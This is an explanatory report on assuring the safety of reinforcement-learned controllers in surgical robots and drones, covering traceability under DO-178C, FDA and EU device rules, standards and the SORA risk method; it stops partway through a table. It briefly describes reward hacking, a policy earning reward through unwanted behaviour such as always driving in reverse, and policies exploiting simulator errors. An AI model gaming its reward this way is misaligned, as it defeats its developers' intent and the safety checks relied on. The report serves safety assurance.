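# Safety assurance for learned control policies in surgical robots and autonomous drones

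## What a learned controller is and what assuring it means

A controller is the part of a machine that determines, many times a second, how the machine moves next. In most surgical robots and drones, engineers write the controller by hand, using equations of motion and explicit rules. To produce a learned controller, a training program adjusts a large set of numbers, usually in a simulator, until the machine performs well. Those numbers then determine how the machine moves. Safety assurance means showing, with evidence an outsider can check, that a machine is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have done this for hand-written software for decades, but much of their method depends on tracing each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, which a learned controller doesn't have.

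### A small control task

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple delivery vehicle with two driven wheels. It must reach a goal in a simulated arena that also contains an obstacle and eight unsafe zones where its cargo might be harmed. Three rings of 16 range sensors, one ring each for the goal, the zones and the obstacle, supply 48 readings at every time step. These readings are the state (strictly an observation, since they include only what the vehicle can sense). The action is a pair of wheel speeds, each between −1 and 1, and the policy is the function that turns the readings into those speeds. A control engineer would call the policy the controller. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (Sherifi, 2024) also matches the environment to the plant and the reward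 to the cost function.

The reward is a number that the simulator returns after each action. For this vehicle it is

reward = β × (previous distance to goal − new distance) − penalty

where β is a constant and the penalty is 0.1 for a time step inside an unsafe zone, 10 for hitting the obstacle and otherwise zero. One attempt from a random starting layout is an episode. It ends when the vehicle reaches the goal, hits the obstacle or uses up 500 time steps. Reinforcement learning means running many such episodes and changing the policy, by trial and error, so that the total reward goes up.

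The total usually discounts future rewards. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, with γ between 0 and 1, so at γ = 0.99 a collision 100 steps away counts for about 3.7 instead of 10. The value V of a state s then obeys the Bellman equation, V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γV(s′)], so the best action a is the one that maximises the immediate reward R plus the discounted value of the next state s′. Imrie and colleagues trained two neural networks on this principle. A "critic" network estimates how much reward will follow from an action, and an "actor" network shifts towards actions with higher estimates. The actor is the policy and the only one of the two networks that goes into the vehicle.

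The reward sets trade-offs that are not stated outright. Without discounting, the progress terms over an episode add up to β times the difference between the first distance and the last, because every intermediate distance cancels. The route therefore affects the total only through the penalties, and one collision is penalized as much as 100 time steps in the unsafe zones. That ratio is a tuning choice. The formula in the paper also has a sign error. It subtracts penalties that are already negative, so taken literally, a collision would earn ten points. The trained vehicle hit the obstacle in fewer than 8% of test runs, so the code presumably had the sign right. Still, one wrong character in a reward can reverse what a policy learns, and nobody could find the error by reading the finished network.

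### Demonstrations, and policies that keep learning

A policy can also be learned from people, without a reward. In imitation learning, developers record what a surgeon or pilot saw and did, then train a network to reproduce the action from the observation. Competent people rarely get into bad situations, so the recordings hardly cover them. A small error puts the policy in a situation no expert demonstrated, and further errors follow. A policy trained by reinforcement learning does encounter bad situations during training, but only the ones its simulator can produce. Developers often combine the two methods, starting from demonstrations and refining the policy with a reward.

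An auditor can search the fixed set of recordings used in imitation learning for gaps and mistakes, but reinforcement learning generates its data during training, from the policy's own actions. In AMLAS-RL, a method for building a safety argument, Imrie and colleagues therefore use training, test and verification plans where a supervised project would use datasets. They add that single actions are hard to label safe or unsafe, and that one has to judge whole sequences.

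Developers must also choose whether to freeze the policy before use or let it keep learning in service. Sherifi warns that learning involves trying actions whose results are not yet known, and on an aircraft the people on board would bear the consequences. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, raise a less obvious problem. A conventional safety argument rests on predictions that engineers make at design time, but a program that keeps learning may come to make different decisions from those it made in testing. A frozen policy is at least the same policy that was tested, even if its operating conditions have since changed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI on these grounds and, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, will limit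 its first approvals to the frozen type.

### The terms of assurance

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. In Bragg and Habli's example of a canister of high-pressure gas, the gas is the hazard and the canister bursting is the accident. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. A stronger canister or a relief valve lowers the risk, although the gas is still there. Hazards in surgery and flight might include an instrument tip too close to an artery, or two drones on converging paths with too little room left to turn.

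Engineers turn each hazard into a safety requirement, a measurable limit. The delivery vehicle must reach the goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and keep the probability of a collision at or below 0.1.

Verification means showing that the system meets its stated requirements. In 1,000 trials the vehicle reached the goal 60.2% of the time and averaged 15.94 time steps in the unsafe zones, and Imrie and colleagues judged the requirements met at that stage. That is generous for the unsafe-zone requirement, because its limit of 20 time steps applies to every mission, and many missions could exceed it even with an average below 20. Validation means showing that the system and its requirements are right for the intended use. Someone validating the vehicle would ask why a delivery service should accept a vehicle that fails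 to reach its goal in about four missions out of ten.

The operating domain is the set of conditions (anatomy, weather, traffic, sensors) in which the developer claims that the policy is safe. The vehicle's domain allowed objects in any free position. When the verification team started the vehicle 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle, success fell to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.48 steps, so it failed two of its three requirements in part of its domain. The developer of such a vehicle has to improve the policy or claim safety for a narrower domain.

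A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Bragg and Habli note that "acceptably safe", "system" and "environment" all need definitions before the argument can start. For a reinforcement learning system, the environment matters most because the rewards come from it.

### How the trace from requirement to code breaks

Aviation has the most explicit version of the conventional method. Its software standard is DO-178C, called ED-12C in Europe. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes development as starting with capturing the requirements and then validating them. Engineers break the system requirements down into high-level software requirements, and those into low-level requirements and an architecture, from which programmers write source code. Testers then check the software against both the high-level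 and low-level requirements.

A trace links the steps from requirements to code in both directions. It shows that every requirement has code that implements it and that every line of code has a requirement that justifies it. According to *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021), it is infeasible to demonstrate that the implementation is complete without this trace. Testers supplement the trace with structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code their tests ran. Code that no requirement-based test reaches points to a missing requirement, dead code or an unintended function.

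If an engineer had written the delivery vehicle's controller by hand, it would contain a rule such as "if any obstacle reading drops below 0.3 metres, stop both wheels". A reviewer could trace that rule to the collision requirement, and a tester could place an obstacle at 0.29 metres and then at 0.31. A policy network with 48 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and two outputs is small by current standards, but it holds 78,850 numbers, and no group of them is the stopping rule. The code that multiplies readings by these numbers is short and can be traced to a requirement to evaluate the network, but the numbers determine how the vehicle behaves. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that traceability breaks here because the real source code is the training process and the weights, and the requirements document specifies neither.

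In aviation, a joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, began work on the problem in 2019. It involved more than 500 engineers and researchers, including regulators, by the time *EUROCAE WG114* (Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, 2021) described its progress. The committee first produced a gap analysis, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), which compares existing software, hardware and system standards with the way developers build machine learning. SAE International explains that the committee needed this analysis before it could write a new means of compliance, which is a method or standard that a regulator accepts as showing that a rule is met. Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* reports that the committee found existing standards inadequate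 for certifying safety-critical AI.

Bezzecchi and colleagues give the reasons. The intended behaviour emerges from training, whereas a conventional project specifies it in "shall" statements. Engineers cannot read the weights, so they cannot trace a requirement to its implementation. They can no longer use coverage to distinguish good tests from bad ones, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, and a single test case can score 100%. Unintended behaviour is harder to predict and find, partly because gaps in the training data can cause it.

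A frozen neural network ordinarily gives the same output for the same input, as conventional software does. The vehicle's policy, for example, comes from an algorithm with "deterministic" in its name. The common explanation that the break comes from a lack of determinism, which *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* gives, is therefore wrong, or at least imprecise. Bezzecchi and colleagues are more accurate when they say that the outputs are neither random nor unpredictable and that the logic comes from learned correlations. An engineer can run a frozen policy on the same reading a thousand times and get the same wheel speeds each time, but still have no requirement to trace them to.

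The committee's analysis mostly concerns datasets, and reinforcement learning adds more steps between a requirement and the trained weights. A requirement first becomes a term in a reward, the reward is applied to experience from a simulator, and that experience shapes the weights. Part of the requirement can be lost at each step. The vehicle's limit of 20 time steps became a penalty of 0.1 per step, so the reward doesn't contain the limit itself, and it omits the energy limit entirely. Imrie and colleagues also warn of reward hacking, where a policy earns a high reward through unwanted behaviour. Their example is a vehicle that always drives in reverse, which incurs no penalty in the simulator but could be dangerous depending on how the cargo sits. The committee plans a separate gap analysis for reinforcement learning. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists that document as a draft due in June 2027,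 and the general machine learning standard, ED-324, as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The committee's 2021 roadmap had scheduled the standard's first issue for 2022.

A learned controller breaks only part of the trace. Engineers can still trace a hazard to a requirement and a requirement to a test, but they lose the step in between, where a reviewer used to read the code. Assurance therefore has to rely more on evidence about what the policy does and on the conventional components around it. Sherifi proposes pairing a learned controller with a backup that engineers develop under the existing standards, so that the component with final authority can be traced in the usual way.

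### Tissue and air

A surgical robot works in contact with soft tissue. How far that tissue stretches before it tears depends on the patient's age, disease and earlier operations, and the robot has no sensor that can measure this limit beforehand. A policy that learned how hard to pull on typical simulated tissue may pull too hard on a real patient's. But the movements are slow, a surgeon is present, and the arm can usually stop. Stopping can still cause harm if the gripper is holding tissue under tension beside an artery.

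A drone should avoid all contact, and it has little time to react. Two drones flying towards each other at 15 metres per second each close the gap by 30 metres every second, a gust can use up much of a drone's safety margin, and a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air. The people underneath are third parties who never agreed to the flight, whereas a patient has consented to the operation. The operating domains also differ. A drone operator can measure wind and visibility and set limits on them, although both may change before landing, while a surgical team often learns what the tissue is like by pulling on it.

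### What has reached approved products

Approving learned control is different from approving learned perception. Perception turns sensor data into a description, such as which patch of an image is a blood vessel, and control turns a description into movement. A person or a hand-written controller usually has a chance to catch a perception error before anything moves, whereas a control error directly affects how the robot or drone moves.

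The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*. Machine learning in surgical robots mostly helps the physician see or plan. MedTech Dive reported that new software for Intuitive's Ion, which guides a thin catheter through the lung, compares live images with the original plan and adjusts the view along the route. However much of this software is learned, it changes what the physician sees, and the physician still steers the catheter. At a workshop on 2 and 3 December 2026, announced in *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026), the FDA was still gathering opinions on how to weigh the benefits and risks of robots that do more by themselves.

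The best-documented case in aviation is a compact neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, a task that involves neither perception nor control. The FAA agreed with the company on a means of compliance for it. Cofer, who wrote the account of this with Bezzecchi and Fabre, works for Collins. The function is rated level D, near the bottom of aviation's scale for how much harm a failure could do, and the pilot can ignore its advice. According to the same account, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency will at first accept only supervised learning that finishes before deployment, will not allow it at the two most critical levels, and has not yet fully addressed reinforcement learning.

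None of these cases amounts to approval for a reinforcement-learned policy to move an instrument inside a patient or to fly an aircraft. Approval records are a poor guide to the control software that drones use, because many small drones fly under operating rules that do not require an aviation-style review of that software.

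## Which rules a learned surgical robot must meet

Suppose a company sells a surgical robot with three instrument arms, which the surgeon steers from a console. The company wants to add a learned policy that can control the third arm. The surgeon uses that arm to grip a fold of tissue beside an artery, then presses a button. The policy then moves the arm to keep the tissue taut and out of the way while the surgeon dissects with the other two. Neither the United States nor the European Union has a rule written for such a product, so the company has to work out how the general rules for medical devices apply to it.

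### Class and route in the United States

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers of low-risk class I devices follow general controls, such as rules on labelling and quality systems. Makers of moderate-risk class II devices must also meet special controls, which are requirements written for one type of device. Class III is for high-risk devices.

Agler (2026), a deputy director of the FDA office that covers surgical devices, described the routes to market in the talk *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* on 4 August 2026. In a 510(k) submission, the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The De Novo route is for a device that would fit class II but has no predicate. For premarket approval (PMA), the usual route for class III, the company must show safety and effectiveness directly.

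Most surgical robots have gone through the 510(k) route, often with little new evidence from patients. In November 2023 the FDA cleared a version of Intuitive's da Vinci SP with a feature that lets the surgeon adjust the depth of an instrument arm's pivot point. According to the summary in Innolitics' *K231798* (2023), Intuitive supplied no clinical data and relied on software verification and validation, a human factors evaluation (a study of how people use the device) and life testing. The lack of clinical data is easier to accept for a machine with a long record under surgeons' control. Surgeons used da Vinci robots in more than 3.1 million procedures in 2025, according to MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices*.

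Virtual Incision, another manufacturer, took the De Novo route for its surgical robot in February 2024. The special controls in Innolitics' *DEN230025* (2024) include a user training programme, human factors testing, and labelling that must summarise the clinical results in detail and state that the device has not been evaluated for cancer outcomes. Once the FDA grants a De Novo request, the device can serve as a predicate, and its special controls apply to later devices of the same type. So the first company to get a learned tissue-holding arm through this route would determine much of what its competitors must show.

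Autonomy makes the test for equivalence harder to pass. A new device must have the same intended use as its predicate. If its technology differs, the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the company's data must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. For a surgeon-steered arm, the main question is whether the instrument follows the surgeon's hand accurately and without delay. For the learned arm, the FDA would also have to ask whether the policy picks the right movement, and comparison with the predicate can't answer that because the surgeon picks the predicate's movements.

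If the FDA finds no equivalence, the new device falls into class III by default. The company can then make a De Novo request, arguing that general and special controls are enough to manage the risk, or apply for a PMA. Agler warns that adding autonomy may turn a class II device into one that needs a PMA. The wording of existing classifications also suggests this. FDA's *Product Classification* entry for one type of surgical robot describes a system that "allows a qualified user to perform surgical techniques", which is an awkward description of an arm that retracts tissue by itself. For the tissue arm, the choice between De Novo and PMA would probably depend on how well the company can limit the worst outcome, since a torn artery is more dangerous than a torn fold of fat.

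Agler's list of new risks starts with a machine carrying out an error before the user can interrupt it. An arm moving at 20 millimetres per second covers 5 millimetres in a quarter of a second, which leaves a surgeon almost no time to react. Agler also lists failure to adapt to unusual anatomy, users who reject the automation, and users who trust it too much. To mitigate these risks, Agler suggests familiar kinds of evidence: bench tests, animal and clinical studies, human factors tests, precision and accuracy tests, and algorithm validation. Agler doesn't say how much of each would be enough for a given level of autonomy, which is what a developer most needs to know.

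Before building a device, a company can send the FDA questions in a Pre-Submission and get written feedback within about 70 days. It also needs an investigational device exemption before it tests a significant-risk device on patients in a US study. Both steps matter more than usual for a robot arm with a learned control policy, because few of the FDA's expectations for evidence are published.

### How autonomous cleared robots are

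In its public description of surgical robots, the FDA assumes that a person is in control. According to *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, these devices don't count as true robots, since they can operate on a patient only while a person directly controls them.

Researchers use finer scales. The Levels of Autonomy in Surgical Robotics run from 1 to 5:

- **Level 1, robot assistance:** the surgeon controls the instruments continuously, and the robot steadies, scales or guides the movement.
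- **Level 2, task autonomy:** the surgeon starts a specific task and the robot carries it out.
- **Level 3, conditional autonomy:** the robot proposes how to do a task, and the surgeon selects or approves the plan.
- **Level 4, high autonomy:** the robot makes decisions about the procedure under a surgeon's supervision.
- **Level 5, full autonomy:** the robot performs the operation without a surgeon.

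Reviewers classified 42 (86%) of the 49 surgical robots that the FDA cleared from 2015 to 2023 as level 1 and three (6%) as level 3, which leaves four at level 2. The tissue-holding arm belongs at level 2.

These autonomy levels describe how decisions are divided between the surgeon and the robot, not whether the controller is learned or hand-written. A robot that cuts bone along a path the surgeon approved beforehand may be quite autonomous without using any learning, and its engineers can still trace each movement to a requirement. So the few cleared robots above level 1 are weak evidence that the FDA would accept a learned policy at the same level.

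Moon Surgical's Maestro system is a closer precedent. It holds the camera during keyhole surgery, and its learned perception leads directly to movement inside the patient. In the function that Agler presented, machine learning algorithms recognise and track the surgical instruments in the picture, and the system automatically moves the camera to keep a chosen instrument centred. The FDA cleared it through a 510(k) (K242323). Agler presented it alongside a function for Covidien's Touch Surgery Aide that also tracks instruments by machine learning but only marks on the screen where an instrument left the view.

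Still, a developer should be careful about how much to infer from Maestro. According to Agler, it uses learning for recognition and tracking. A few lines of conventional code would be enough to get from "the instrument is left of centre" to "move the camera left". Errors are also less serious with a camera than with a gripper. A camera that follows the wrong instrument spoils the view, but the surgeon notices at once, whereas a gripper that pulls the wrong way can tear something before anyone notices.

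This difference suggests rating a device separately on how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. On 18 August 2026, the FDA proposed such a scheme for discussion in a paper on a different technology, medical devices that use generative AI. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says the paper covers risk assessment, evaluation before marketing and monitoring afterwards. The paper also covers foundation models and agentic AI. It has no legal force. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes it as a framework for dialogue, not draft guidance or policy.

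In surgery, the scheme would rate the on-screen marker low on both independence and consequence, the Maestro camera fairly high on independence and lower on consequence, and the tissue arm high on both. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales and asks the FDA to refine them and use them to set expectations for evidence, a step surgical robotics lacks.

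The paper probably doesn't cover a small policy network trained by reinforcement learning, because such a network is not generative AI in the ordinary sense. However, some newer robot policies generate movements with the same techniques that produce images or text. A company using one would have to ask the FDA which set of expectations applies.

### The 2026 draft guidance on surgical robots

In late September 2026 the FDA published its first formal draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit for robotically assisted surgical devices. The 50-page draft covers system stability and latency, the control of instrument motion and position, visualisation, software, wireless technology, cybersecurity, sterilisation, clinical data, labelling and training (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*).

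Several of these would apply to the tissue arm whether a surgeon or a learned policy controls it. Latency is the delay between a command and the movement. A surgeon steering the arm sees the delay and compensates for it. In the learned arm, force readings also reach the policy late, so the tissue may be tighter than the last reading showed by the time the policy reacts. A policy trained in a simulator without that delay could overshoot. Tests of motion and position control would show whether the arm goes where the policy sends it, but not whether the policy should have sent it there.

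According to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), the draft covers only software-controlled, teleoperated systems under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. It excludes autonomous robots and robots whose console is outside the operating room, though the FDA noted that some of the recommendations may be relevant to them. It also excludes robotic interventional catheters.

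The word "supervision" makes it unclear whether the tissue arm is within the scope. A surgeon at the console watches the arm and can take back control at any time, so the company could argue that the whole system is supervised and therefore within the scope. The FDA could answer that the arm is an autonomous system while the policy holds the tissue. I expect the FDA's reading to prevail, because hardly anyone proposes leaving a surgical robot unwatched, and the exclusion would cover almost nothing under the company's reading.

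Manufacturers have objected to other parts of the draft. According to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*, industry and patient groups want the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements, align the draft with its other guidance, and address questions about animal testing and the evaluation of simulations. Targeted News Service reported that the Advanced Medical Technology Association, a trade body for device makers, asked for a more risk-based and less prescriptive text in a letter of 23 November. The questions about animal testing and simulation matter most for a learned policy, because its developer has run far more simulated procedures than anyone could perform on animals and needs to know how many of them the FDA will accept as evidence.

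Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that finishing the document is among the FDA's top priorities for the fiscal year that ends in September 2027. The final version of the guidance on AI-enabled devices, which the FDA published as a draft in January 2025, is also among them.

The agency is at an earlier stage with autonomous robots. One goal of its December workshop was to deepen its understanding of user experience, according to FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026). Medmarc lists terminology among the workshop's topics, so the vocabulary for a future guidance is unsettled. Public funding is moving faster. Medmarc reports that ARPA-H, a US government health research agency, will provide up to $175.3 million over five years for autonomous surgical robots,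 including ones that treat strokes from inside blood vessels.

### Closed-loop control as a precedent

The FDA has guidance on devices that act on a patient without waiting for a person. *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that measure something in the body and adjust a treatment in response, such as an insulin pump that follows blood glucose or an anaesthesia machine that follows brain signals. Its scope is limited to devices that control a physiological variable by delivering or removing energy or a substance such as a drug, so it doesn't cover a robot holding tissue. The robot's control loop is the same, though, with a force sensor in place of the glucose sensor and a motor in place of the pump.

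The FDA recommends constraining what the controller can deliver, for example with upper and lower limits, and limits on the total over time, the rate of change and the overshoot. An anaesthesia machine, for instance, should never deliver gas with less than 21% oxygen, whatever its algorithm calculates. For the tissue arm, the equivalent limits would be a maximum pull, a maximum time under tension and a maximum change in force per second.

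A device also needs a fallback mode, the state it enters when it detects a fault. If a sensor comes loose, a drug pump can alert the user and continue at a fixed rate. The arm could lock in place, but tissue moves with every breath, so a locked arm may pull harder than a moving one. The FDA also recommends that a fallback mode not hinder the user from taking over, and that designers allow for the user's reaction time. If a company relies on the user to spot a developing danger and step in, it should provide human factors results showing that this works.

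Some of the FDA's advice on testing suits reinforcement learning well. The agency recommends testing the finished device under normal and foreseeable worst-case conditions, including differences between patients and changes within one patient. It accepts that animal and clinical studies may not cover every relevant scenario, and that computer models can supplement or replace some of these studies. It generally expects the model used to evaluate a controller to differ from the one used to design it, and recommends checking a model against independent data. A company should therefore not test its policy only in the simulator used to train it, because the policy may have learned to exploit that simulator's errors. Animal studies are for questions that analysis, bench tests and clinical studies cannot answer, and the company has to justify its choice of animal.

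In another of the FDA's examples, a clinical study might support a table of doses that staff apply once an hour, while an automatic controller applies the same table far more often. The company then has to consider how the more frequent updates affect the patient. Likewise, a surgeon may reposition a retractor every few minutes, while a policy could adjust it many times a second, so evidence that surgeons' retraction is safe doesn't show that thousands of tiny corrections are safe.

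In the document, the FDA states that it does not intend to give specific recommendations on machine learning and refers developers to its staff. It does ask them to describe the model, the training process and the data, and to explain how the patients in the data represent the intended patients. Developers who train a policy in simulation have no straightforward way to answer that last request, because their simulated patients are settings in a program.

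The precedent is also weaker than the similarity of the loops suggests. Many closed-loop devices control one number, and a manufacturer can test how the response varies across a few settings. A policy that reads camera images has far too many possible inputs to test this way. SAGES (2025), a society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, argues in a white paper that current rules suit devices with fixed functions, and that regulators often rely on technical benchmarks that may not translate into patient outcomes. For the tissue arm, average force is easy to measure, but no one has established which force profile leads to fewer injuries.

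### Europe's two laws

To sell the robot in the European Union, the manufacturer needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. The regulation divides devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. For every device above class I, a notified body, which is an organisation that a member state has designated to assess devices, must check the manufacturer's work before sale. The manufacturer must meet general safety and performance requirements, support them with a clinical evaluation, and keep collecting data once the device is in use. Programmable devices must perform repeatably and reliably, and the manufacturer must reduce the risk from any single fault. A frozen policy meets the repeatability requirement fairly easily, but reliability on unfamiliar tissue is much harder to show.

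Surgical robots usually fall into class IIb, but under the regulation's Rule 22, a therapeutic device is class III if it has a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how the device manages the patient. Closed-loop systems are one of the rule's examples. A policy that estimates how much further a fold of tissue can stretch, and pulls accordingly, comes close to fitting this description. The company could argue that measuring force isn't diagnosis. If the device were still put in class III, the company would normally have to run a clinical investigation, and the notified body would examine the device's own file. For class IIb, the notified body may instead assess a representative sample of similar devices.

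The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs a notified body's assessment. The Act's definition of a safety component includes any part whose failure would endanger people's health. The tissue policy therefore qualifies as a safety component, even though it is meant to hold tissue rather than protect anyone.

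The company must then manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation, and make the system record events automatically. It must also write clear instructions, design the system so that people can oversee and stop it, and make it suitably accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks. The notified body checks these requirements as part of the medical device assessment, so there is no separate AI approval.

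The Act's data requirements fit reinforcement learning badly. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, but much of the data from trial and error records mistakes that the policy learns from. The nearest equivalent to such a dataset would be a record of the conditions the simulator could produce, including the range of tissue stiffness, the positions of the artery and the sensor noise. A company would have to persuade its notified body that this record satisfies the law.

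The Act as adopted applies its high-risk duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date, to 2 August 2028 at the latest. In December it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of these duties would no longer apply to them directly. A developer should check the current consolidated text of the Act and treat August 2027 as the deadline unless that text gives a later one.

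### What the standards add

Medical device laws mostly set goals, and manufacturers use technical standards to show that they have met those goals. In Europe, a manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. In the United States, the FDA recognises certain standards and accepts declarations of conformity with them. Following the standards is generally voluntary, but a manufacturer that doesn't must justify another method. ISO 13485, on quality management, is an exception in the United States because the FDA wrote it into its binding quality system regulation, effective 2 February 2026.

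A manufacturer following ISO 14971, which covers risk management, must identify hazards, estimate and control the risks, and keep checking them after sale. The manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, because the standard sets no limit on how often a robot arm may injure an artery.

IEC 62304 covers the life cycle of medical software, from planning to maintenance. The work it requires depends on the software's safety class. Software is in class A if it cannot lead to an unacceptable risk, class B if it could lead to a minor injury, and class C if it could lead to serious injury or death. Manufacturers may consider protective measures outside the software when they assign the class. The tissue policy would be in class C on its own, but a mechanical clutch that slips before the pull becomes dangerous might justify a lower class.

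For class C, engineers must write a detailed design for each software unit and verify the code against it. They can do this for the program that runs the network, but with the weights they meet the same obstacle as in aviation. The external clutch also helps here because it moves part of the safety argument to a component that engineers can design and test in the ordinary way.

IEC 80601-2-77 supplements IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for electrical medical equipment, with basic safety and essential performance requirements for robotically assisted surgical equipment. Essential performance means a clinical function whose loss or decline would create an unacceptable risk. Keeping the arm's pull below a stated limit would be a natural candidate, and the company would then have to show that the limit holds even when a component fails. The standard covers the equipment, so meeting it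 would not show that the policy makes good choices.

### Binding, recommended and missing

| Rule or document | Standing | Consequence for the tissue-holding arm |
|---|---|---|
| US device classes and routes to market | Binding | FDA authorisation before sale; autonomy may rule out a 510(k) |
| US quality system regulation, with ISO 13485 | Binding since 2 February 2026 | Controlled design, production and records |
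| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding | Notified body assessment; possibly class III |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding law; 2 August 2027 as adopted, postponement proposed | Data quality, event logs, human oversight, robustness |
| ISO 14971, IEC 62304 and IEC 80601-2-77 | Voluntary, but the usual way to show compliance | Risk file, software records, equipment tests |
| FDA closed-loop guidance, 2023 | Recommended, for a different type of device | Model for force limits, fallback modes and worst-case tests |
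| FDA draft on surgical robots, 2026 | Draft; excludes autonomous systems | Useful for latency, motion control and training |
| FDA paper on generative AI, 2026 | Discussion only | Possible model for grading autonomy against harm |
| FDA guidance on autonomous surgical robots | Missing | Evidence agreed case by case with reviewers |
| Medical standard for rewards, training simulators and policy weights | Missing | Company must propose and defend its own method |
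| Clinically validated measures of safe retraction | Missing | Company must link force data to patient injury itself |

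## Which rules a learned drone controller must meet

Aviation regulators have no finished rule for a controller trained by reinforcement learning either. But for small drones, they mostly judge the flight by where it goes, who is underneath and what else is in the air. They look closely at the software only when the flight is risky enough.

Suppose an inspection company flies two drones along a suburb's power lines, out of the pilot's sight. Each drone weighs 12 kilograms, measures 1.5 metres across and cruises at 15 metres per second. They start from opposite ends of a line and must pass each other. The company has trained a policy that controls how each drone turns, climbs or slows when their paths converge. One pilot watches both drones on a screen and can override the policy.

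### Design assurance levels

In crewed aviation, engineers first work out the worst effect each function's failure could have. That effect determines the function's design assurance level (DAL), from A to E, and the level determines how much evidence the developer must produce. The table gives the usual failure limits for large airliners and the number of objectives in DO-178C, the software standard.

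| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Limit per flight hour | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 69 |
| C | Major: much higher workload, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
| D | Minor: slight reduction in safety margins | No fixed figure | 26 |
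| E | No effect on safety | None | 0 |

The limits apply to failures of the system. For software, engineers use the objectives instead of a failure rate, because a bug appears whenever the conditions that trigger it occur, not at random.

The objectives at levels A to C include checking source code against low-level requirements and measuring structural coverage, two steps that do not work for a neural network. Level D requires neither, which partly explains why the Collins Aerospace altitude adviser, a level D function, was a manageable first case for the FAA.

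### Europe's three categories

The European Union doesn't apply this system to every drone. Its regulation on drone operations, 2019/947, divides flights into three categories by risk.

In the open category, the drone weighs less than 25 kilograms, stays within the pilot's sight and below 120 metres, and keeps away from crowds. The operator needs no authorisation for the flight, and no authority checks the software beforehand. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) doesn't allow autonomous operations in this category, but the regulation counts a flight as autonomous only if the pilot cannot intervene. A developer can therefore test a learned controller on a home-built drone in this category if a pilot can take over. At this weight, the flight must stay at least 150 metres from residential, commercial, industrial and recreational areas and must not endanger bystanders.

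The specific category covers flights that break one of those limits but are less risky than those in the certified category. The operator normally needs an authorisation from the national aviation authority, based on a risk assessment. The two inspection drones fall into this category because they fly out of sight.

The certified category includes carrying passengers, flying a drone of three metres or more over crowds, and carrying dangerous goods that could harm others in a crash. Both the drone and its operator need certificates, as in crewed aviation, and the developer must meet the corresponding assurance levels.

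### One SORA assessment

Operators in the specific category usually follow the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. EASA accepts SORA as a means of compliance. The figures below follow version 2.5.

The operator first assesses the risk to people on the ground. A table gives an intrinsic ground risk class for each combination of drone size, top speed and population density. The inspection drones are 1.5 metres across, so they fall in the column for aircraft of up to 3 metres and 35 metres per second. The densest part of the route has 2,000 people per square kilometre, so the operator uses the row for fewer than 5,000, which gives a class of 6.

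Each class represents roughly ten times the risk of the one below. If a crashing drone sweeps 65 square metres of ground where there are 2,000 people per square kilometre, 0.13 people will be in its path on average. To meet SORA's target of about one death per million flight hours, the drone could lose control no more than about once in 130,000 hours, assuming everyone in its path dies.

The operator can lower the class with mitigations. A parachute backed by medium-quality evidence lowers it by one point. The class drops another point because most people along the route are indoors, where a 12-kilogram drone is unlikely to hurt them. The final ground risk class is 4.

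Next comes the air risk class, which runs from ARC-a, where crewed aircraft hardly ever fly, to ARC-d, for places such as the surroundings of a busy airport. A flight below about 150 metres in uncontrolled airspace over a built-up area starts at ARC-c. The operator then combines the two classes to find the specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL):

| Final ground risk class | ARC-a | ARC-b | ARC-c | ARC-d |
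|---|---|---|---|---|
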